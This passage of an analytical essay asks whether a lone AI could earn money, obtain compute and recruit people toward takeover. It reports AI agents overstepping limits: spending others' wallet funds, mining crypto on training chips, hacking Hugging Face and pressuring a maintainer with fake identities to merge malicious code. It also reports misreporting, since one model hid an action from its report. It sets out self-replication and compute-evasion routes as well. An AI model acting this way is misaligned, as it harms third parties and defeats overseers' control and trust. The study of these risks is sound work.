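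*AutoVend* (2026) makes the job harder by giving the agent a network of vending machines and charging it for each restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple set of rules for managing stock. If an ordinary program can run a business better, that business is a poor source of income for an AI that has to pay for expensive computing.

Still, the models have improved a lot. In one run of Backlund and Petersson's original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, declared the business closed, and then sent emergency emails about the continuing fees. An AI that responded this way to a delivery problem could not have carried out any of the well-known takeover plans.

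Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. In Project Vend, Anthropic's series of trials with Andon Labs, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into giving discounts. Anthropic reported better results from a second round with newer models and better tools for tracking costs. But when one agent ran a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* that December, with another as its chief executive, the business collapsed. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent running the kiosk started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

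Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours, and told it to make as much money as possible in any business it chose. None of them earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses from job seekers on a technology forum and spammed them. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight.

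Most human founders would also have no sales after three days. But the agents' $2,800 computing bill was larger than the $2,100 they had received in total. An AI without a lab's funding would have run out of money before it found a customer, unless it stayed idle even longer.

### Trading

An AI could trade without meeting anyone or delivering goods, but it would need an account with a broker or an exchange and money to trade with. If it started with $300 and earned 50 per cent in a year, an extraordinary result for a professional, its $150 profit would pay for little more than one day of computing at Bottleneck Labs' rate.

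An AI with so little capital therefore has to trade very often or take enormous risks. High-speed trading is crowded, and the firms that do well own costly equipment, including computers housed next to the exchanges and radio links between cities. A language model that writes 100 words a second takes a hundredth of a second to write one word, and such firms may trade many times in that interval. The AI would have to write a separate trading program, as its competitors' engineers do, and rent space for it near the exchange. By an estimate a reader gave Grace, even an AI that captured this whole market would make only a billion or two a year. That would be plenty to support itself, but the AI would need a lot of money before it could compete.

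An AI that could read everyone's private messages could do very well in the markets, as defenders reply, but it would already have broken into the world's communications, and getting its first money would no longer be much of a problem. The reply is more persuasive for a smaller break-in, such as reading one company's results before they come out. However, exchanges and regulators look for suspiciously lucky traders, and an AI would be less able than a human insider to explain why it owned the shares.

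Even with hundreds of millions of dollars in hand, Gwern's Clippy rejects share trading as too slow.

### Gifts from admirers

The artist and researcher Andy Ayrey built Truth Terminal, an AI persona on the social network X, and ran its account. In 2024, a stranger, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, found its posts amusing and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as a grant. Somebody then created a joke cryptocurrency based on themes it often posted about. Truth Terminal promoted the cryptocurrency, and admirers sent the AI coins that were soon worth over a million dollars on paper.

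Andreessen's gift alone would pay for more than a year of computing at $133 a day. No agent in the freelance or business tests earned close to that much real money. The persona didn't need a bank account, because a cryptocurrency wallet requires only a secret key.

But Truth Terminal had help from Ayrey, who set up its account, looked after the wallet, and gave Andreessen a person to deal with. The gifts also depended on novelty, and an AI that begs amusingly for money probably won't find a rich patron once many others have done the same. An AI can't hide while it is entertaining the public, so this route suits one whose goals look harmless. An admirer who gives an AI money because it is funny has no reason to look into what else it might do with the money.

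### Theft and fraud

Human criminals make fortunes from theft and fraud. An AI could steal without having a good reputation, but it would need access to something valuable, a way to take it, and a way to keep the proceeds long enough to spend them.

In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a test of how well AI agents could rob smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. In tests on simulated copies, the agents took about $4.6 million in simulated money from contracts that human thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended.

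Those contracts all had a flaw worth exploiting, whereas a real thief has to find one. The researchers also gave the agents 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694. The search by OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476 in computing, leaving a profit of $218.

That is a tiny profit, but it came from models that are now more than a year old. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose*, reports that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, took the money from 72 per cent of the vulnerable contracts in OpenAI's own test. Here too, the figure measures skill at exploiting existing flaws and is a poor guide to income. An AI searching for new flaws has to exploit them before other thieves do, and before the contracts' owners use the same models to find and fix them. As models improve, a search is more likely to find any flaw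 that is there, but fewer flaws may remain.

Fraud has a different weakness because it depends on the victim paying. When its emails stopped getting through, Qwen 3.8 decided to send strangers invoices for work it hadn't done. The agents' invoices totaled $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs voided them all immediately. Some recipients might have paid without checking, but the payment company would have known whose account it was and could have frozen it.

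Researchers explicitly told the agents in the contract test to find flaws to exploit. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model took test Ethereum, worth almost nothing, without any such instruction. OpenAI had asked it to update a crypto trading program and get it running on Sepolia, a network where developers practise with test tokens, which required a small fee. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company "supplied no funded wallet" and gave the model no permission to use one it found for itself.

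Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes how on 26 June the model tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it searched 362 accounts that anyone could open with publicly known phrases, and spent the tokens in one of them. According to its log, it considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then left the matter out of its final report.

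OpenAI discovered this three months later, on 25 September, when it audited old runs. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports the company's conclusion that a model may decide for itself that taking something will do little harm, and then take it without the owner's consent.

The model was trying to finish its task, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was saving up for itself. It succeeded only because nobody had protected the tokens. If they had been valuable, somebody else would probably have emptied the account already. The incident is therefore weak evidence that an AI could steal enough to support itself, but much better evidence that a model may take what it needs without permission, fail to mention it, and go unnoticed for months.

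ROME, an experimental agent from a lab associated with Alibaba, took computing power instead. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious activity from the researchers' training servers. ROME had diverted chips meant for its own training to mining cryptocurrency (doing calculations that a network rewards with coins). It had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer.

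The researchers wrote that ROME had not been prompted to do any of this and that its task didn't require it. They attributed the behavior to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards an AI for getting results. Live Science reports that nobody knows what led to the mining in particular, and suggests that the training data may have included examples of it.

Mining cryptocurrency suits an AI with no identity because it requires no customers or employers. But if mining on rented chips reliably earned more than the rent, the chips' owners would mine with them instead of renting them out. Mining is therefore profitable mainly for someone who gets the chips and electricity free, as ROME did. The firewall alerts recorded ROME's activity but not its earnings, so we can't tell from them whether it earned any coins.

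### Can agents pay their own way?

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built small artificial worlds in which agents had to pay for their own existence. Each world had six agents and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, and its balance changed each day as follows:

new balance = old balance − 3 − (0.08 × calls to the model) + rewards for work + gifts received − gifts made.

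An agent that reached zero energy was eliminated. Agents could create new energy only by solving puzzles from a hacking competition. Three puzzles appeared each day, with rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units.

In the main experiment, which covered 12 worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. They made 18,349 calls to the model over 791 days of agent life, so their running costs were

(18,349 × 0.08) + (791 × 3) ≈ 3,841 units.

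Their work therefore earned about a quarter of the energy they used, and nearly all the rest came from the 2,736 units they started with. At their average rate of use, the starting grant alone would have kept an agent going for about eight days, but agents lasted eleven on average. Of 34 gifts to agents that didn't have enough energy for the next daily charge, 30 kept the recipient going for at least another day, though the gifts only moved energy between agents.

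The three daily puzzles were worth 70 units and six agents used about 29 units a day, so a group that solved them all would have built up a steady surplus. The agents ran out of units because they solved too few puzzles. These proportions don't apply to real money, because the researchers chose the rewards and charges.

In the real economy, too, no agent in these tests is known to have earned enough to cover its running costs for long. GPT-5 came closest by searching for flawed contracts, but the money it took from them was simulated. Truth Terminal received more than enough money to cover its costs, but all of it came from gifts.

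This could change quickly. Under the assumptions in the freelance table, Fable 5 would cover even its maximum computing bill if clients accepted 24 per cent of its projects instead of 15.8 per cent. The top score on the index has risen by more than that difference in less than a year. Falling prices for freelance work might offset some of the gain, but cheaper computing would add to it.

People also supplied much of what the agents needed.

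| Success | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Fable 5's accepted freelance projects | The commissions, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and up to $150 of computing for each project |
| Profits on the simulated vending machine | $500, the machine, and a simulated market |
| Truth Terminal's gifts | An operator, an account on X, and the money itself |
| New flaws in blockchain contracts | The computing, and a list of contracts to search |
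| ROME's mining | Alibaba's chips and electricity |
| The OpenAI model's test tokens | OpenAI's computers, an internet connection, and accounts that strangers had left open |

An AI could easily replace some of this help. If it could make a steady profit, it might well get its first $500 from a single gift or a few small jobs, and the list of contracts is public. An identity is harder to replace, especially if the AI is trying to work or trade legally, because the sites it uses may ask for documents or a video call. Computing is the largest expense, and in all of these tests people paid for it before the AI had earned anything.

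However, the AIs in the takeover stories also begin on computers that their makers pay for, so using a company's chips is not a fair reason to dismiss what ROME and the OpenAI model did. The company may be monitoring those chips, which makes them harder for an AI to use unnoticed. Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught ROME, but OpenAI took 91 days to find out what its model had spent.

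## Getting machines to run on

An AI that stays on its developer's computers doesn't have to pay for them, but the developer can switch it off. An AI could also use other people's machines without their consent, rent machines in the cloud, or buy its own.

| Source | What the AI needs | Capacity | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer's machines | The access it already has, and nobody checking how it uses it | Up to hundreds of thousands of chips | The developer |
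| Other people's machines, without consent | Skill at breaking in, and targets with suitable chips | Many home computers, few powerful servers | The owner, an internet provider or the police |
| Rented cloud machines | Money and an account | Whatever it can afford and a provider will rent to it | The cloud company or the payment company |
| Bought machines | More money up front, a building with power, and somebody to install them | A few servers at first | The helper, the landlord, the electricity company or the police |

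### Inside the developer's data centre

A developer's data centre offers the most capacity, and the AI is already there. It could start extra copies of itself alongside the ones the company knows about.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could keep themselves running in this way. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers that work as one system, and the researchers told it to keep that service available. An automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service, so to succeed, the agent had to set up a separate copy that the process would not shut down.

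Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 70 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent, but 14 of the 21 model versions never did. Many of them could copy themselves but put the copies in the wrong place. Mistral Small started new instances in every run, but always where the process would shut them down.

The agents were following instructions, so we can't infer from the test whether they would have tried to survive without being asked. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better. But even the successful copies were on the same cluster, and its owner could have switched them all off.

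In July 2026, a much larger group of agents got out of control at OpenAI. The company was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Two researchers from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they write that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

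According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer for their test worked, which is a different aim from finding new machines to run on.

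OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these agents on its own machines, given them tools and paid for their computing, so they did not start with nothing. At $133 a day each, the figure for Bottleneck Labs' agents, 1,200 agents would cost about $160,000 a day, though OpenAI's real costs may have been very different. That daily cost is ten times the balance GPT-6 Astra had at the end of its simulated year of selling snacks. The agents could also find allies nearby. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, as saying that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs living in its infrastructure".

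Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Even if she is right, a takeover that began like this would not be a lone seed scenario, because a large company had equipped the AIs. The incident is evidence of what AIs can do with that support, but it doesn't show how an AI without it would get that far.

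OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but it did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It admits that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against a company determined to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

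### Breaking into other people's machines

An AI without money could get out of its developer's reach by breaking into somebody else's computer and copying itself there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested both steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave each agent a host machine and a target machine, which ran a website with a deliberate security flaw. They told the agent to break into the target and set up a working copy of an AI model there. A run counted as a success if the copy replied to the researchers' test question.

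| Model | Whose weights it copied | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 97% | 81% |

An older Qwen model with 35 billion parameters never left a working copy. Neither did OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.4 did in 33 per cent of runs. All these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Refusals were common, with GPT-5.4 refusing in 46 of 82 runs. Excluding them makes sense when estimating what an AI that was trying to escape could do, because such an AI would not refuse.

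All three Claude models took control of the target nearly every time. The rise from 6 to 81 per cent, between models released nine months apart, therefore came almost entirely from the later model being better at getting the copy to work. After breaking into a computer, an AI still has to move a very large file there and install the software to run it.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, whose weights are public, instead of copying themselves. In some runs the agent downloaded Qwen from the internet rather than copying it from the host, though nobody had suggested this. An AI that escaped by this method would leave a weaker model running in its place, and that model might not share its goals.

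Researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada, and it spread copies of itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. Each new copy broke into the next machine. This was one demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate. In a separate series of tests, the larger Qwen3.5-122B left a working copy on the second machine in the chain in 9 per cent of runs and on the third in 6 per cent.

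Real systems would be harder to break into than the test targets, which each had one easy flaw and kept login details where an intruder could find them. None had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally use. The agents also knew the target's address, and the researchers had made sure the target had enough GPUs and disk space. Outside the laboratory, an AI would have to search the internet for a poorly protected server with powerful chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle to self-replication there.

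### Why home computers make poor hosts

There are far more home computers than GPU servers, but a large model has to be split across many home computers, and the links between them are slow. Chips inside one server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, whereas internet delays would limit a copy of Mistral Large 4 running on home computers to about one token every two seconds. The AI could try to make up for this by working on many texts at once, but the connections would then have to carry more data.

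One forum commenter worked through the case of a model that takes up ten terabytes and has to pass on about 32 kilobytes per token. If servers in a data centre exchange one gigabyte a second, the link can carry about 30,000 tokens a second. The commenter thought this would probably be enough, but only just. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second sends 2.5 million bytes a second, so its limit is

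2,500,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 76 tokens a second

for all the texts together. The model would occupy 625 home computers with 16 gigabytes of memory each, and their owners would keep switching them off.

Training a new model this way would be even harder. In Gwern's story, Clippy trains a stronger successor on a billion captured devices. Suppose each computer held 16 gigabytes of weights and had to upload a correction of the same size after every round of training. At 20 megabits a second, each upload would take nearly two hours, and 10,000 rounds would take about two years. The AI could save time by uploading corrections less often, but training would still be far slower than in a data centre.

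A model that fits on one computer avoids this problem. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre GPU, and Air and colleagues expect models of that size to run on the best gaming cards. But an AI that relied on such a model would lack the abilities of a larger one.

### Renting and buying

An AI with money can rent machines instead of breaking into them. Air and colleagues put the rent at $1 to $2 an hour for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B, and $5 to $8 an hour for one that can run Qwen3.5-122B. The $50,000 that Truth Terminal received would rent the cheaper machine for about three to six years.

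Even a modest income might be enough to rent a machine. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of an agent that wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. At $1 an hour, the cheaper machine costs $168 a week. But one good week doesn't show that the agent could keep earning, or that a model small enough for this machine could do the same work.

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI that can support itself indefinitely without human involvement. They give it four properties:

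- Operational independence: it can do its work without people overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can get and spend enough money or computing power to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when its circumstances change.

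If an agent runs on one rented server, the cloud company can stop it by closing the account, even if the agent has enough money to pay rent for years. Qu and colleagues therefore expect a persistent agent to spread copies across several providers. Some providers accept cryptocurrency, so the agent wouldn't need a bank account. It would have to make new copies faster than people removed old ones.

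We can apply this condition to the third machine in Air and colleagues' chain, where Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6 of 94 runs. At that rate, a copy would need about 16 attempts to produce one successor. If each attempt took an hour, the AI would spread as long as its copies survived for more than 16 hours on average. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would be plenty of time. But this assumes an endless supply of easy targets. If the copies relied on the same payment account or left the same traces, people might also find and remove many of them at once.

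Qu and colleagues think self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term because the technology for each part already exists. But they acknowledge there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, and that agents still make errors that build up during long tasks.

If the AI buys its own machines, no cloud company can close its account, but somebody has to take delivery, find a room and connect them. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles boiling non-stop. That might overload the wiring in a flat but would hardly stand out in an office building. The person looking after the server could also unplug or sell it, and the AI couldn't take them to court.

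### Could anyone stop it from buying compute?

In one forum discussion, commenters disagreed about whether people could stop a runaway AI with money from getting compute. One thought it would be hard to stop the AI from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for compute, and that its copies would be easier to detect the more work they did. This commenter also argued that if the world could agree to slow down AI development, it could agree to restrict runaway AIs too.

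Others replied that GPUs are spread all over the world and nobody tracks many of them. The AI could rent them from companies that barely check their customers, or get people to buy them on its behalf. Even if some countries introduced strict controls, others might not. The AI could also divide its copies into separate groups, so that finding one group would not expose the rest. Governments have found it very difficult to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks organized this way.

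One reader had just rented three servers with eight H100s each without an identity check. Those 24 chips would be enough to run one copy of Mistral Large 4, including the spare memory it needs. This was one person's experience, and providers may have become stricter since, but an AI would need only one provider that still doesn't check identity.

The two sides also disagreed about what would happen during a slowdown. An AI company is easier for governments to find and stop because it needs human employees, whereas runaway AIs would have no staff and might keep improving while the companies paused. One commenter guessed that powerful runaway AIs might make a serious slowdown attempt 20 per cent less likely to work.

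The commenter who argued in most detail that a runaway AI would be hard to shut down still did not expect it to get even 5 per cent of all GPUs. They thought the world could keep it away from most of the supply, and that its position would worsen as manufacturers became more careful about who received new chips. On this view, an AI with money could probably keep itself running somewhere but would struggle to match a large company's computing power.

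Even a small share of the world's chips could run many copies of an AI. If all of them could run 100 million copies, 1 per cent could run a million. Stricter identity checks would make it harder for an AI to reach a million copies, but they wouldn't stop it if it could find enough people willing to sign the contracts.

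## Finding people to act in the physical world

Until capable robots are common, a lone AI has to get people to act for it in the physical world. With money, it may be able to rent servers by itself, but somebody has to sign for a delivery, wire up a machine or, in Yudkowsky's original scenario, mix the contents of the parcels.

### Three kinds of helper

People might help an AI for money, because they are mistaken or frightened, or because they want it to succeed.

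*Hired helpers* do a job for pay and don't know whom they are working for. They can collect a parcel, photograph a building or assemble equipment, as long as the job looks legal and safe. The AI loses them when it stops paying or when the job looks suspicious. Losing a helper is usually a minor setback, because another stranger can run the same errand.

*Deceived or pressured helpers* act on a false belief or under a threat. They can provide things that aren't for sale, such as an employee's password or a programmer's approval of a software change. But losing one of these helpers can expose the whole plan. An employee who finds out that a "colleague" doesn't exist will stop helping and probably warn everyone else, and a blackmail victim has a reason to go to the police from the first day.

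*Knowing allies* know they are working for an AI and choose to do so. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit them by sincerely promising better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Only knowing allies can deliberately keep the AI's secret, or use their own judgement to protect the AI when something unexpected happens. They can also betray it, and they know enough to do serious damage.

A helper may move from one group to another. For example, a man whom an AI pays to look after a server may eventually guess what is running on it, and he then has to decide whether to keep helping the AI.

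### Why would anyone follow an AI?

A critic argued in 2022 that people who write AI takeover stories take human followers for granted. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler reshaped the world largely because huge numbers of people obeyed them. The critic attributed this obedience more to the leaders' presence, speeches and past achievements than to their intelligence. An AI that communicates by text or video can't win a battle in front of its troops. It could use a human front man, but would then depend on him to keep its followers loyal.

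The AI could also bribe or threaten people. The critic replies that successful leaders did not rely mainly on bribes and threats, and that governments can freeze the accounts from which an AI pays its helpers. Even an AI with its own territory would face blockades and sanctions. The critic also asks where an AI would learn to manage people, since humans need years of practice with each other and many clever people never become good at it.

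One commenter answered that people without a title have often ruled through someone who had one, though that person sometimes stops listening. The commenter also thought that a charismatic AI might not need to hide, because it could lead a group of people like Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. The commenter expected future AIs to have learned to handle people by reading the whole internet and talking to millions of users.

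That last answer has proved right about conversation, but the critic is right about front men. If Andy Ayrey had kept the money that admirers sent to Truth Terminal, the AI could hardly have complained without his help. People who rule through a figurehead usually control something the figurehead needs, such as the treasury or the palace guard. An AI in a lone seed scenario controls nothing like that at first. At best it can offer advice, which might be enough to keep a front man whose business would fail without that advice.

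The critic doesn't call any of these difficulties impossible to overcome, and how much they matter depends on what an AI wants from people. Changing someone's opinion, getting them to do one thing, and keeping an organisation loyal when loyalty is dangerous are very different tasks. Yudkowsky's protein plan requires a single act from one stranger, not the loyal organisation that Napoleon needed.

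### Changing an opinion

The best evidence on AI's ability to change opinions comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at Oxford and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human.

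The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, voted on which policies to argue about and got about eight hours of paid research time. The most persuasive of them could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
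|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap between them and the AI but did not close it.

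Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

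So the AI's lead seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply, not from special charm. It might lose that lead on a telephone call, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. An AI that only equalled a champion debater would still be formidable, because it could hold thousands of conversations at once. But the critic doubted that an AI could inspire devotion, and a 15-minute argument about public policy doesn't test that.

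The new opinions didn't last well either. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that needed someone to stay convinced would probably have to keep talking to them, which would be easy with someone who used it every day but difficult with someone who had reason to avoid it.

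### Getting a single act

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Participants who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and detected neither effect.

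Donating the pound meant giving up real money, but it was easy because the participants had only just received it and the charity was well known. A lone AI would need people to do stranger things, sometimes against their own interests.

Yudkowsky ran a series of role-plays, beginning in 2002, to test whether someone could be talked into a dangerous act. He played an AI locked in a box, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who had to talk to him by text for at least two hours and won by refusing to let him out. The volunteers had said that no AI could persuade them. Yudkowsky won the first two games and one of three later games for higher stakes. He never published the conversations, so nobody can check how he won. The games also differed from a real case because a human played the AI, the gatekeepers had volunteered, and opening an imaginary box hurts no one. They are reasonable evidence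 that people overestimate their own resistance, but weak evidence of how often a real guard would give in.

In another well-known case, from 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center who were testing GPT-4 for OpenAI had it hire a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 came up with the lie, but it didn't hire the worker by itself, as people often say it did. The researchers had pointed it towards TaskRabbit and operated the site on its behalf.

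An AI agent now needs much less help to hire someone. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs, choose workers and pay them. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some of the first offers, including $100 for holding a sign in a crowded place and a request to pick up a registered package from a post office. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick. According to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*, more than 160,000 people soon signed up, but only 81 AI agents were posting jobs. The site now claims over 787,000 profiles, though a profile doesn't guarantee a worker who will show up.

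Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software. A person could have been behind any of them, although some accounts posted job after job less than a minute apart. The median pay was $25. One account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body." Another, called Clawdia, wanted an item delivered to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time.

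The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, so workers could not tell whether they would be working for an AI. An AI hiring helpers would therefore not have to lie about what it was.

The 303 jobs had places for 12,049 workers, but employers had filled very few of them. The paper's tables put the share at 0.8 per cent, and a different count in its text would make it 2.4 per cent. The same tables list nearly 30,000 applications, so the site had plenty of willing workers but few serious employers. Only 14 jobs required a worker to be in a particular place, which an AI can't do for itself.

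The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports a similar experience from the worker's side. The journalist, Reece Rogers, offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agents contacted him. When he applied for jobs, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. A human employer might have realised that so many messages would put him off.

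A few weeks after the launch, Futurism reported that holding signs had become the site's typical job. Those jobs mostly advertise the idea that AIs hire people. In a statement published by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company claims that it now supports more practical projects, including an AI-managed laundromat.

The site holds each payment in escrow until the employer approves the work, so neither the worker nor the AI has to trust a stranger completely. The protection isn't perfect, since one of the researchers did a small job as part of an application and never got a reply or any money. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI employer as a person. That hardly matters for a $25 errand, but it would matter a good deal to a laboratory technician considering a year's work, or to an AI that had paid him in advance.

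### A maintainer who said no

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to trick real people into helping it. AISI was testing seven models on a hacking exercise, with internet access and without the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve its code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also sent files to other people, hoping that they or their AI coding assistants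 would run them. One recipient was suspicious enough to open the code only in an isolated environment.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The agent hadn't been told to deceive anyone, but it had a very difficult task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agent thought the people were part of a fictional scenario.

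The attempt failed only because people were careful, and AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. An AI looking for one helper can also keep asking new people. If one person in a hundred would agree to a request, the chance that at least one of 300 people agrees is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

That calculation leaves out what the other 299 people do. Suppose one in a hundred of those who refuse also warns somebody. Even if the AI stops as soon as anyone agrees, there is about an even chance that a warning comes first. The AI can ask as many people as it likes to run a harmless-looking errand, because hardly anyone will raise the alarm, but each request involving malicious code or a dangerous parcel risks a warning. Yudkowsky's plan therefore works best if the helper thinks that mixing the parcels is an ordinary job.

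Some agents in AISI's tests also found help without involving people. One posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

### Keeping an organisation loyal

An AI that needs one act done can ask many people until one agrees, but a secret organisation survives only if all its members keep cooperating. If 20 people know the secret and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it for a year, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. After two years it is 13 per cent. These figures are invented, and real conspirators influence each other, but a larger or longer plot gives more chances for someone to change their mind.

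An AI could reduce this problem by keeping its involvement secret. Most organisations rely on wages rather than devotion to a Napoleon, and their staff would leave if the pay stopped. An AI that owned an apparently normal company through a front man could hire managers, drivers and technicians who each knew only their own part of the work. This is the best answer to the critic, and such a company would provide much of what an AI needs to support itself and grow.

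Hiring or deceiving people stops being enough once the authorities know that an AI is behind the company. They can freeze the company's accounts and tell its employees whom they have been working for. Most hired helpers will then quit, and deceived ones may become witnesses. The AI will have only the allies who knowingly helped it. If it still needs people, it will need the kind of loyalty the critic was writing about.

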